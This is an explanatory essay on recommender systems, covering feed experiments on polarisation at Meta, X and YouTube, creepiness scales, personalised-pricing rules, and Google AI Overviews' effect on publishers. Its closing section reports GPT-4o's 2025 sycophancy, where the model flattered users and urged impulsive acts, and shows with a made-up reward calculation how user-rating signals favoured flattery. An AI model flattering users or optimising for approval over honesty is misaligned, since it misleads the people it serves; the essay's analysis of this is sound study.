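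Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm would have shown only about 22% less. This figure is rough because the dates don't match exactly and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. The emergency changes affect the finding on misinformation more directly than the one on polarisation.

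The emergency changes are also evidence about Meta's incentives. Bagchi and colleagues cite Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code* for claims by some Facebook employees, in internal documents and interviews, that the company reversed the changes to grow. If the employees are right, Meta gave up a feed with less misinformation for the sake of growth. That looks more like a conflict of interest than a wrong proxy, since an operator whose only problem was a wrong proxy would have welcomed such a feed.

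Cunningham (2023) instead questions how much the experiments can reveal about society. Three of them found effects on affective polarisation below 0.03 SD, while in the United States it rose by about 1.1 SD over 40 years. But people's feeds had been changed for only about six weeks, on average, when they answered the surveys, and the feeds of their friends and family were left unchanged. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An effect of just under 0.03 SD would then become 0.3 to 0.6 SD, up to about half of the 40-year rise.

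Cunningham still doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Many other countries have social media but have not had a similar rise.

Researchers also paid people to leave the platforms temporarily. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports experiments that recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. It compares people who deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election with people who did so for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These effects are small, but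 they suggest that the average user wasn't getting much happiness from time on the platforms. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm, because people who leave Facebook also lose messages, groups and photos from friends.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

The Facebook experiments changed many things about a feed at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change on X (formerly Twitter), without the company's help. They built a browser extension that intercepts a person's feed, scores the political posts with a large language model, and reorders the feed before the person sees it. The scores cover eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as hostile if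 it expressed at least four of these attitudes, and about one post in ten did.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. The extension did not change anyone's feed for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

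People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term American trend. A 91% cut in hostile posts had no larger effect than a 23% increase, so it would be unwise to use these figures to predict the effect of other changes.

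Emotions also changed briefly. When the extension asked people how they felt as they scrolled, those shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those shown more rated it about 5 points higher. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent, likes or reshares when people saw fewer hostile posts, and they conclude that any effect is probably small. These people liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. The experiment was too small to rule out chance, but X might want more evidence before making the change permanent, because a real drop of more than a third in resharing would matter to a social network.

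Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate ones, but political posts in general got more than other posts. So an algorithm that ranks by engagement may make a feed more hostile partly because it promotes political posts, even if its engineers don't intend this.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments tested what happens when people lose an algorithm they have used for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people gain one. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a newest-first feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the newest-first feed.

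Switching from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 SD. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views, even though that part of the experiment had three times as many people. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or wellbeing.

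The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. A newest-first feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so those activists' posts would still appear after the person switched back. At the end of the experiment, only 599 participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their newest-first feed. Among those who had started on that feed, people assigned to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their newest-first feed than people assigned to stay.

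This is some of the best evidence for a loop through individual users. The algorithm's choices changed whom people followed, which is a feature loop, and also seem to have changed their opinions, which is an individual loop. The same newest-first rule also produced different feeds depending on what people had used before, so the standard theory of performative prediction, which does not account for such history, may fit feeds badly.

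Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had already used the algorithm, so the accounts they followed may have preserved its effects after Meta turned it off. But people who choose a newest-first feed may also react differently from other people. Those in Gauthier and colleagues' study were older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but the researchers couldn't measure traits such as a desire for control. The effect they found came mainly from Republicans and independents.

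The experiment doesn't show why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. Elon Musk's preferences could have played a part, since he had owned the company for more than six months. But an earlier study found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content. Engagement is another possible reason, since posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the newest-first feed.

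### Why the results differ

The experiments asked about the other party at different times, which seems to explain some of the disagreement:

| Experiment | Comparison | Time of the question | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Algorithm or newest first | Right after each tweet | 0.17 SD worse with the algorithm |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts or the usual feed | While scrolling | 3.24 degrees warmer |
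| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts or the usual feed | The day after the study | 2.11 degrees warmer |
| Guess and colleagues | Newest first or algorithm | About six weeks in, on average | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm or newest first | After about seven weeks | No detectable change |

The effects are largest when people are questioned right after reading a post. Someone who has just read an insult may report disliking the other side more, but forget the insult by the next day. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's* adds that stable attitudes rarely respond to short-term product changes.

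Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the effect in Piccardi and colleagues' study was still there the day after it ended. Cunningham cites a rise of about 25 points in an index of affective polarisation as equal to 1.08 SD, so one SD is about 23 points. On that scale, 2.11 degrees is roughly 0.09 SD, or three times the limit that Cunningham gives for the Meta experiments. (Nyhan and colleagues themselves claim only to rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, which leaves room for one this size.)

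A more likely explanation for the remaining gap is that Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to polarise people. Facebook's newest-first feed contained less incivility but more political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have cancelled each other out. A newest-first feed is also not a neutral baseline. Tech Policy Press notes that one made up entirely of friends' original posts would probably perform quite differently from one that includes other material.

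An experiment's conclusion also depends on which outcomes it measures. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only feelings about the parties, they would have reported that X's algorithm had no political effect. In an earlier experiment, from 2018, leaving Facebook for a month reduced a combined index of polarisation by 0.16 SD, and researchers often cite this as evidence that Facebook increases polarisation. Cunningham points out that the largest change was in answers to a question about how often people saw news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. The study's two measures of affective polarisation didn't change significantly.

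Finally, the treated and control groups weren't fully separate. As Iyer explains, Facebook users with a newest-first feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. If the algorithm had led those friends to share angry articles, the articles would have appeared in both kinds of feed.

### YouTube and the 86% figure

Claims that YouTube radicalises its viewers became common after the 2016 election. The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022) traces them to Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, who reported that more than 80% of the videos YouTube recommended after searches for "Trump" or "Clinton" favoured Trump. The O'Reilly essay put the figure at 86% of 1,000 recommended videos and attributed it to a feedback loop that rewarded anger.

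The essay misstated the figure. The Daily Dot reported that more than a third of the videos were neutral or unrelated to the election. Of the other 643, 551 favoured Trump and 92 favoured Clinton. So 86% of the partisan videos favoured Trump, but only about 55% of all the videos did. The six-to-one ratio among partisan videos is still a large imbalance. YouTube disputed the method and said its recommendations reflected what people searched for, what they chose to watch and how many videos were available.

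The recommendations that Chaslot's project collects are also poor evidence for the loop in the essay. AlgoTransparency, which he leads, describes a program that searches for a candidate, clicks the first recommended video six times in a row, and repeats this many times. The account has no viewing history, so the results can show what YouTube suggests to a new viewer, but not whether someone's own viewing leads to increasingly extreme suggestions.

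Zeynep Tufekci, who compared YouTube to a school cafeteria, did make that second claim. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, she noticed during the 2016 election that whatever political content she searched for, YouTube recommended something more extreme. She thought viewers' tastes then adjusted to what they were shown. In the five-loop classification, this is an individual loop, though one person's searches can't establish how common it is.

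Larger audits also had trouble with personalisation. Pew Research Center (2018) made more than 170,000 "random walks" through YouTube's recommendations, starting from videos on over 14,000 popular channels. These covered far more of the site than Tufekci could, but they didn't simulate a viewer whose tastes change. Pew also surveyed users and found that 81% watched recommended videos at least occasionally, though only 15% did so regularly.

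Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains why outsiders find it hard to measure how YouTube's recommendations affect viewers. Some people have certainly become radicalised on YouTube, but individual cases don't show how often this happens or whether the algorithm caused it. Researchers can ask people to donate their viewing histories, or can collect recommendations automatically. Donated histories don't establish the cause either, because someone who watches many extreme videos may have been looking for them.

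Later research has mostly not supported the strong version of the claim. Milli and colleagues summarise studies in which people often reached extreme channels through links on other websites and through their own subscriptions, and Gauthier and colleagues cite several that found little evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube. Platformer's *Rethinking the power of the YouTube algorithm* reports on a study in which far-right viewing grew, but not because of recommendations. YouTube has changed its algorithm repeatedly, so these findings don't show that the 2016 version had no such effect. The X experiment is also a reason not to assume that subscriptions are free choices, because an earlier recommendation may have led to them.

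### Creators who adapt

The political scientist Kevin Munger explains YouTube's far-right period mainly by what people were uploading. In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, he writes that from about 2013 to 2017, English-language YouTube had plenty of far-right videos in the style of internet culture and almost no left-wing ones, so the algorithm had little else to recommend to people who liked politics in that style. He also discusses a podcast about Caleb, a young man who got out of the far right by watching more YouTube videos, these from creators with the same style but a broadly left-wing perspective. Recommending more of what someone likes can apparently lead them toward the far right or away from it, depending on who is making videos.

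But what people upload depends partly on the platform. YouTube told creators in 2012 that it would favour watch time, and they can see which of their videos do well. Munger (2024) argues in *The YouTube Apparatus* that radicalisation is best understood as accelerated feedback in which audiences and creators radicalise each other. Using fifteen years of data on YouTube's supply and demand, he finds that some types of creator respond to this feedback more than others, which affects the mix of politics that people watch. This is the exogenous feedback that Gilbert and colleagues imagined for their video app.

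Adaptation also occurs outside politics. The O'Reilly essay describes children's videos that show someone slowly unwrapping toy eggs, some with up to 66 million views, and attributes them to the incentives of both YouTube and its creators. This explanation is plausible, but the view count alone doesn't show how much of the videos' popularity comes from the algorithm and how much from small children liking surprises. Munger's data has a similar limit, because a creator who makes more of whatever got the most views is responding to both the audience and the ranking.

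If creators adapt to ranking, comparisons with a newest-first feed will underestimate the algorithm's effect. Milli and colleagues point out that people may already have learned to write tweets the algorithm promotes, and those tweets then appear in both feeds. Giving a few thousand users a different feed won't change what creators write, because they still get their views from everyone else. To measure this effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language, creators included, and wait for creators to change what they make.

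## What makes a system intrusive, and can it be measured?

The experiments on feeds measured how far a ranking can change what people see, whom they follow and what they think. Steering people like this is one part of *intrusiveness*, which is how far a system reaches into a person's information, attention or choices. The other parts are the information a system collects, what it infers from that information, and how far it interrupts people. The parts can differ a lot within one product:

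| Part | What someone could measure | Gmail's spam filter | YouTube's recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Kinds of data, and how long the operator keeps them | Private email and what users do with it | Viewing history, clicks and ratings |
| Inference | Traits or actions that the system predicts | Whether a message is spam | What a viewer will click next |
| Interruption | Alerts and pop-ups per day | Almost none | Depends on the viewer's notifications |
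| Steering | How much choices change when the output changes | Affects which messages people read | Drives more viewing than subscriptions or search |

Nobody could sensibly combine these measures into a single score like the O'Reilly essay's "creep factor", because alerts per day and kinds of data have no common unit. Some are also easier to measure than others. Anyone can count the notifications on their phone. Researchers can measure steering by changing a system's output and watching what people do, as in the experiment that moved Google's top result down the page. Collection and inference are harder to measure from outside, because people rarely see what an operator stores or concludes about them.

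### Where information goes

We can't tell from a list of the data a system collects whether anyone should object. Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* discusses practices such as shopper cards and security cameras, which make many people uneasy even when they expose no secrets. She uses her theory of *contextual integrity* to judge whether information moves in a way that fits its setting. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes each movement by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information moves.

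To analyse a case, according to privaci.info's *Interactive Glossary*, one identifies the setting and then fills in the five parameters. Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy*, from a textbook on social research, contrasts a doctor who shares a patient's records with another doctor and one who sells them to a marketing company. With some details added, the two cases look like this:

| Parameter | Sharing with a doctor | Selling to a marketer |
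|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient's doctor | The patient's doctor |
| Type of information | Diagnosis and test results | Diagnosis and test results |
| Recipient | A specialist | A marketing company |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | For payment |

Most patients would accept the first and resent the second, although the information is identical. A rule that only sorted data into "private" and "public" would treat them alike.

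Nissenbaum argues that the theory gives grounds for accepting or rejecting new practices, although it starts from existing norms and so could seem to favour whatever people already do. For example, a hospital could defend a new use of its records by showing that it helps patients.

Inference is harder to fit into the table. If a shop records that a customer's cursor hovered over a price, the type of information could be classed as "mouse movement" or "worry about money", and people might accept one but not the other. Interruption hardly fits, because a pop-up can break someone's concentration without using any information about them.

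### Why some technology feels creepy

Creepiness is a feeling, and it can change even when the system hasn't. McAndrew and Koehnke (2016) think creepiness is anxiety about an ambiguous threat. Most people would call a mugger with a gun terrifying but not creepy, because the danger is obvious.

In *A Theory of Creepy*, Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky explain why new technology so often seems creepy. Older norms were clear, and people knew not to look through a neighbour's window even if it was open. New technology makes things possible that no norm covers yet, so people have only a passing intuition about what is acceptable. Tene and Polonetsky consider these intuitions too subjective for a business to turn easily into policy. They recommend more transparency, giving people their information in a usable form, and attention to context.

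*Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)* (Langer and König, 2018) includes the example of someone who phones a friend about a faulty television and shortly afterwards gets a call from the manufacturer offering help. The company may monitor its televisions for faults, or it may have listened to the phone call. Listening would be far more intrusive, but the person can't tell which happened, so both would feel equally creepy.

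### Scales for creepiness

Langer and König made a video of a similar situation. A computer freezes and its owner types a message asking a friend for help. Before the owner can send it, a stranger phones, describes the problem and offers to fix it. Viewers then rated statements about the situation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

The researchers started with 14 statements and dropped four that didn't fit. Five of the remaining ten measure *emotional creepiness*, such as "I felt uneasy during this situation". The other five measure *creepy ambiguity*, such as "I did not know exactly what to expect of this situation". Langer and König tested the scale on four samples:

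| Sample | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Americans | Find which statements belong together | Two groups of five; reliability 0.90 |
| 302 Germans | See whether the groups appear again | Two related groups fitted better than one; reliability 0.87 |
| 153 Germans, mostly students | Compare creepiness with other feelings and traits | Correlation of 0.36 with privacy concerns, −0.39 with a sense of control, and almost none with extraversion |
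| 128 people in a public place | Try the scale without technology | Higher scores at night |

Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the different statements and has a maximum of 1.

In the street study, an experimenter approached strangers and asked them to fill in the questionnaire. Average creepiness was about 2.9 at night and 2.4 in the afternoon, even though the questions were the same, so creepiness can rise without any extra data collection. Scores were also higher when the experimenter was a woman, which the researchers hadn't expected. But there were only two experimenters, one man and one woman, so the difference may have come from those two individuals rather than their gender.

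In the student sample, people who found the situation more transparent reported less ambiguity (a correlation of −0.34) but not significantly less unease (−0.14). Explaining a system might reduce people's confusion more than their discomfort. This is weak evidence, because the study didn't vary how much explanation people received, and the first three samples all watched the same video.

Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues (2021), in *Creepy Technology*, developed another measure, the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale, from earlier research and ten focus groups, and validated it. It measures how creepy a device seems when someone first encounters it, which could help a designer compare prototypes. Konig, Stawarz and Vanderschantz (2025), in *Applying the perceived creepiness of technology scale to social robots*, tried the scale on a range of social robots and found that a low initial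 score doesn't mean a robot is free of problems. Phinnemore, Reza and colleagues (2023), in *Creepy Assistant*, made a separate scale for voice assistants. None of these scales would show an auditor what a device records, because they measure only how people feel.

### Targeted and obtrusive advertising

Advertisers have a commercial reason to find out when intrusion backfires. *Online Display Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) reports a large field experiment on advertisements that matched the content of a web page, as a car advertisement would on a motoring site, and advertisements that were obtrusive, as one covering the article would be. Each tactic increased people's intention to buy when used alone, but advertisements that combined them did worse than those using only one.

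The combination worked worst on people who refused to give their income and for products where privacy matters most, so Goldfarb and Tucker suspected privacy concerns were responsible. The commentary *When Is Less More, and How Much More?* agrees that they ruled out differences in how well people remembered the advertisements, but considers the evidence on privacy preliminary.

An advertiser can match an advertisement to a page without knowing anything about the reader. If privacy concerns caused the effect, people may have suspected tracking that wasn't needed. The result may not apply to advertisements chosen from someone's own browsing history, which do involve collecting data about that person and making inferences from it.

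Interruption and creepiness also seem to bother people in different ways. Moore, Moore and colleagues asked consumers about both in *Creepy Marketing* and found that annoying marketing had mostly to do with tactics and creepy marketing with feelings. The creepy kind involved invaded privacy, behaviour like stalking, and broken social norms.

### Personalised prices

*Personalised pricing* means using data about individual customers to decide what each one pays. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, published early findings about the companies that sell tools for it. They had examined documents from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The examples from the FTC (2025) cover all four parts of intrusiveness:

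| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Collection | A tool records mouse movements and how far down a page a shopper scrolls |
| Inference | A shopper picks fast delivery for infant formula, and the retailer infers a rushed parent who cares less about price |
| Interruption | A visitor to a betting site moves the cursor towards closing the page, and a pop-up shows popular sporting events |
| Steering | A new parent sees the more expensive baby thermometers first |

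These examples are hypothetical, because the FTC had to protect the companies' trade secrets. Lina Khan, then its chair, said in the FTC's announcement that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set prices, but the staff findings don't establish how often this happens. The six companies together had at least 250 clients, but some of the companies objected that their tools didn't set individual prices. In August 2026, the FTC wrote in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* that the extent of the practice "is not well understood".

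Evidence from outside the companies is also limited. The New York City Council cited an investigation in which prices on a grocery delivery platform differed by up to 23% between individuals, according to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026). But the investigation concerned the platform's pricing experiments, which a company can run by assigning prices at random, without using personal data. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that in October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to answer questions about their use of personal data.

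Personalised pricing can help some customers and hurt others. Suppose a shop sells an item that costs it almost nothing, and it has two customers, one who would pay up to $10 and one who would pay up to $6. If the shop has to charge a single price, it earns the most by charging $6 and selling two, for $12. If it can estimate what each customer would pay, it charges the first customer $10, and that customer loses $4. Now suppose the second customer would pay only $4. The most profitable single price is then $10, so the second customer buys nothing, and a personal price of $3.50 would help both that customer and the shop. The limited research that the FTC reviewed suggests that profits usually rise, that some customers gain while others lose, and that customers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated.

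American lawmakers have acted without waiting for better evidence. The New York City Council voted 44 to 5 on November 12, 2026 to ban the use of algorithms to charge customers different prices based on their personal data. As of November 14, the mayor had not yet signed the bill. Smalley lists similar bans in Seattle, New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland. New Jersey also paused new electronic shelf labels for one year, as PYMNTS reports in *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026).

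The New York City bill distinguishes between collecting personal data and inferring it. A shop could give a discount to customers who say they are veterans, but not to customers it has guessed are veterans. A loyalty scheme could reward past purchases if the shop doesn't combine the purchase records with other personal data. These exceptions matter because many personalized prices are discounts, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the FTC.

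The FTC has no power to ban personalized pricing outright, so its draft relies on disclosure. Where customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a business should tell them that the price is personal, what it depends on and which types of data the business uses. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. Disclosure lets people correct wrong data or shop elsewhere, but it doesn't reduce what the business collects.

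### Does intrusiveness add anything to the other axes?

In the pricing example, the shop needs the same information to overcharge one customer as to offer the other a discount. Intrusiveness and incentives can therefore vary separately:

| | Little personal data | Much personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Interests mostly agree | A basic thermostat | A bank's fraud detection |
| Interests conflict | A search engine that hides an advertiser's free link | A shop that charges keen customers more |

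A bank may look for fraud by checking every purchase a customer makes. Both the bank and the customer usually want to stop a thief from using the card, though they may disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. By contrast, the search engine that left out an airline's home page, perhaps to protect its advertising revenue, needed only the person's query.

The two axes are probably correlated in practice. Conflicts of interest and heavy data collection will often occur together, because a business that earns more by knowing what each customer would pay has a reason to collect more data.

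Steering is harder to separate from feedback than collection is, because the choices a system influences often become its later data. Fraud detection, by contrast, can record every purchase while barely changing what honest customers buy. Performative power, which measures how far an operator can change people's behaviour, covers both steering and feedback. One way to avoid counting the same effect twice is to record under steering how much people's choices change, and under feedback only whether those changes return to the system as inputs or training data.

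### Are feelings a guide to harm?

Even some people who worry about privacy want the word "creepy" used less. A Slate article (2012) argues that the sense of creepiness is an unreliable warning of danger because people feel it about everything from holograms of dead musicians to apps that predict where they are going.

People also get used to technology. According to Baseline, a technology magazine, caller ID set off a controversy about privacy in the 1980s, but people now demand that callers identify themselves. Video cameras in public places caused similar anxiety, yet in a 2013 study 70% of Americans thought adding more surveillance cameras was a good idea. Creepiness is therefore a poor measure of harm, because it can fade while the cameras remain in place.

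People can have good reason to stop worrying about a familiar technology if they have learned that it is useful or that their fears were wrong. But a camera records just as much of the street after people stop noticing it. An intrusive system may also cause no unease in the first place, as when a personalised price looks to the customer like any other price.

Constellation Research's *The Triumphs and Failings of "The Creepy Test"* sensibly recommends using the feeling that a system is creepy to spot possible problems, then moving quickly to objective criteria. It adds that critics who can say nothing worse than "creepy" are easy to ignore. The four parts of intrusiveness provide some objective criteria, and contextual integrity helps in judging whether a particular use of information is appropriate.

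The choice between expectations and objective criteria also affects how long a rule will work. The FTC's draft calls for disclosure where shoppers reasonably expect a single price, and it treats loans and insurance differently because those prices have always depended on the customer. If supermarkets made personal prices normal, shoppers would stop expecting a single price and the FTC's case for disclosure would weaken. New York City's ban depends on what data a business uses, so it would still apply even if people got used to personal prices.

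## Where do AI search answers and chatbots fit?

Google Search has moved from one class to another, although its stated purpose has hardly changed. Google's list of company principles, *Ten things we know to be true*, still includes the goal of getting people to "leave our website as quickly as possible". Gomes (2008) explained in *Search quality, continued* that most websites measured their success by how long users stayed, while Google measured its own partly by how quickly they left. In a 2004 interview quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Is Betraying Itself*, co-founder Larry Page criticised web portals for showing their own content above everyone else's, which he called "a conflict of interest".

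In 2010, the blog Understanding Google My Business & Local Search reported that Google had changed "website" to "homepage" in its list, at a time when Google was directing more people to its own pages. The list now uses "website" again, although Google answers many questions itself.

Google does this mainly through *AI Overviews*, generated answers that appear above the search results and list the web pages they draw on. Google introduced them in 2024. They appeared on about 18% of searches in a March 2025 sample and on 43% of American searches by mid-2026. Google also offers *AI Mode*, a conversational version of Search with more than a billion monthly users. In *A new era for AI Search* (May 2026), Google wrote that Search had always had one simple goal, to let people ask whatever they wanted to know. That goal fits both the old product and the new one, because people can ask anything without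 leaving Google.

### Fewer clicks to other sites

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses March 2025 browsing data shared by 900 American adults. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

These figures don't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because the searches were different too. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word and 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types a shop's name probably wants to visit its site, while someone who asks when a war ended may never have planned to click anything.

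Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem by running an experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered an overview, people whose overview was hidden averaged 0.61 clicks on ordinary results and people who saw it averaged 0.38, so the overview cut clicks by 38%. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches, so websites lost roughly ten clicks per hundred searches overall.

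In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. Ad clicks and the number of searches didn't change. People with overviews didn't find search any better or easier than people without them did. A second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, found a similar fall in clicks.

Google disputes that websites are losing out. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), who runs Google Search, wrote that total clicks from Search were "relatively stable" and that slightly more of them were "quality clicks", after which people don't quickly return to Google. She gave no figures, and the total could be stable even if each search produces fewer clicks, as long as people search more. According to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she later said that AI mostly removes "bounce"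 clicks, where someone grabs a quick fact and leaves.

If Reid were right about bounce clicks, the remaining clicks should lead to longer visits on average. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed or how often they bounced. Their evidence on the number of searches is weaker, since people may need more than two weeks to develop new habits.

The effect also varies between websites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French, and estimated that AI Overviews cut search traffic to the English ones by about 5%. This is much smaller than 38% partly because it covers all searches, including those with no overview. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) found that daily comments on Reddit rose by 12% in communities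 that AI Overviews could cite, relative to adult communities that they couldn't. AI Mode then largely removed the gain for content based on personal experience.

News publishers report heavier losses. UCLA Anderson Review notes that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews can't have caused the whole fall, because it began two years before they existed.

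### Publishers who could leave but stayed

Many publishers objected more to having no choice than to losing clicks. A website could opt out of having its text used to train Google's models, but it could keep that text out of AI Overviews only by giving up search traffic. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) describes this as a possible *tie*, in which a firm supplies something indispensable only to those who also accept a second deal. The education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media sued Google in 2025. A US court dismissed both cases, and the companies have appealed.

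Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further in June 2026. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI without being penalised in ordinary search results. The CMA was also concerned that publishers couldn't see how Google used their content and that AI answers didn't credit it effectively.

The European Commission is still investigating AI Overviews. Five French publisher groups added their own complaint in October (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). In a separate case, the Commission found that Google ranked its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than others (*Commission Implementing Decision*, 2026), which Page had criticised portals for doing.

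On August 31, 2026, Google gave every website a setting to opt out of AI Overviews, which Google says doesn't affect a site's ordinary ranking. Almost no sites seem to have used it. A week later, AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of the 14,871 sites Liu examined, all of which already blocked AI companies from collecting their text. Liu inferred the setting's use from citations because only a site's owner can see it. By mid-November, there was still no sign of sites leaving.

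A publisher that leaves doesn't get rid of the AI overview, because Google can write the answer from a competitor's page. The publisher then loses the citation as well as the clicks. Each publisher may be right to stay even if all of them would be better off with no overviews, so staying doesn't show that their interests agree with Google's.

Using the same roles as for the spam filter and the lender, the two versions of Search look like this:

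| Party | Search that sends people elsewhere | Search that answers on its own page |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gains if people return for the next search | Gains if people stay and ask more |
| Users | Gain if the link is good | No measured change in satisfaction |
| Advertisers | Gain if users click | No measured change in clicks |
| Publishers | Gain visitors | Lose about four in ten clicks when an overview appears |
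| Rival AI companies | Little affected | May have to pay for content that Google gets free |

The feedback loop has changed too. As the O'Reilly essay explained, Google learns how good a link is partly from what people do after clicking it. An answer that ends the search produces no click to learn from. There may also be exogenous feedback, since publishers who earn less may write less, which would leave Google with fewer good pages to draw on.

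AI search answers don't create this conflict by themselves. The Washington Post ran a randomised test of AI answers with 37,561 readers of its own site's search. The answers cited up to five of the newspaper's articles, and *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that they made readers' collective attention more diverse. The newspaper runs the search and supplies the articles, so the answers don't take visitors from an outside publisher.

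### How ratings can teach a chatbot to flatter

Chatbots can also have a conflict of interest with their users, but their best-documented failure looks more like a wrong proxy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

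OpenAI has explained how this could happen. Engineers start with a model trained on a large amount of text and fine-tune it on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score each reply, and the engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover things like whether a reply is correct and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

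Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a frank reply or a flattering one. The main reward signal scores the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, but users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight $w$, the total score is:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{ratings}}$$

The frank reply scores higher only if the weight $w$ is below one third. At a weight of 0.2, it scores 0.74 and the flattering reply scores 0.66, so an engineer who tested this change would see no problem. Suppose another team then adds a second signal, also with a weight of 0.2, that gives the flattering reply the same advantage. That change would pass the same test by itself. With both changes, the main signal's weight falls to 0.6, and the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

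These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The company believed that combining several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

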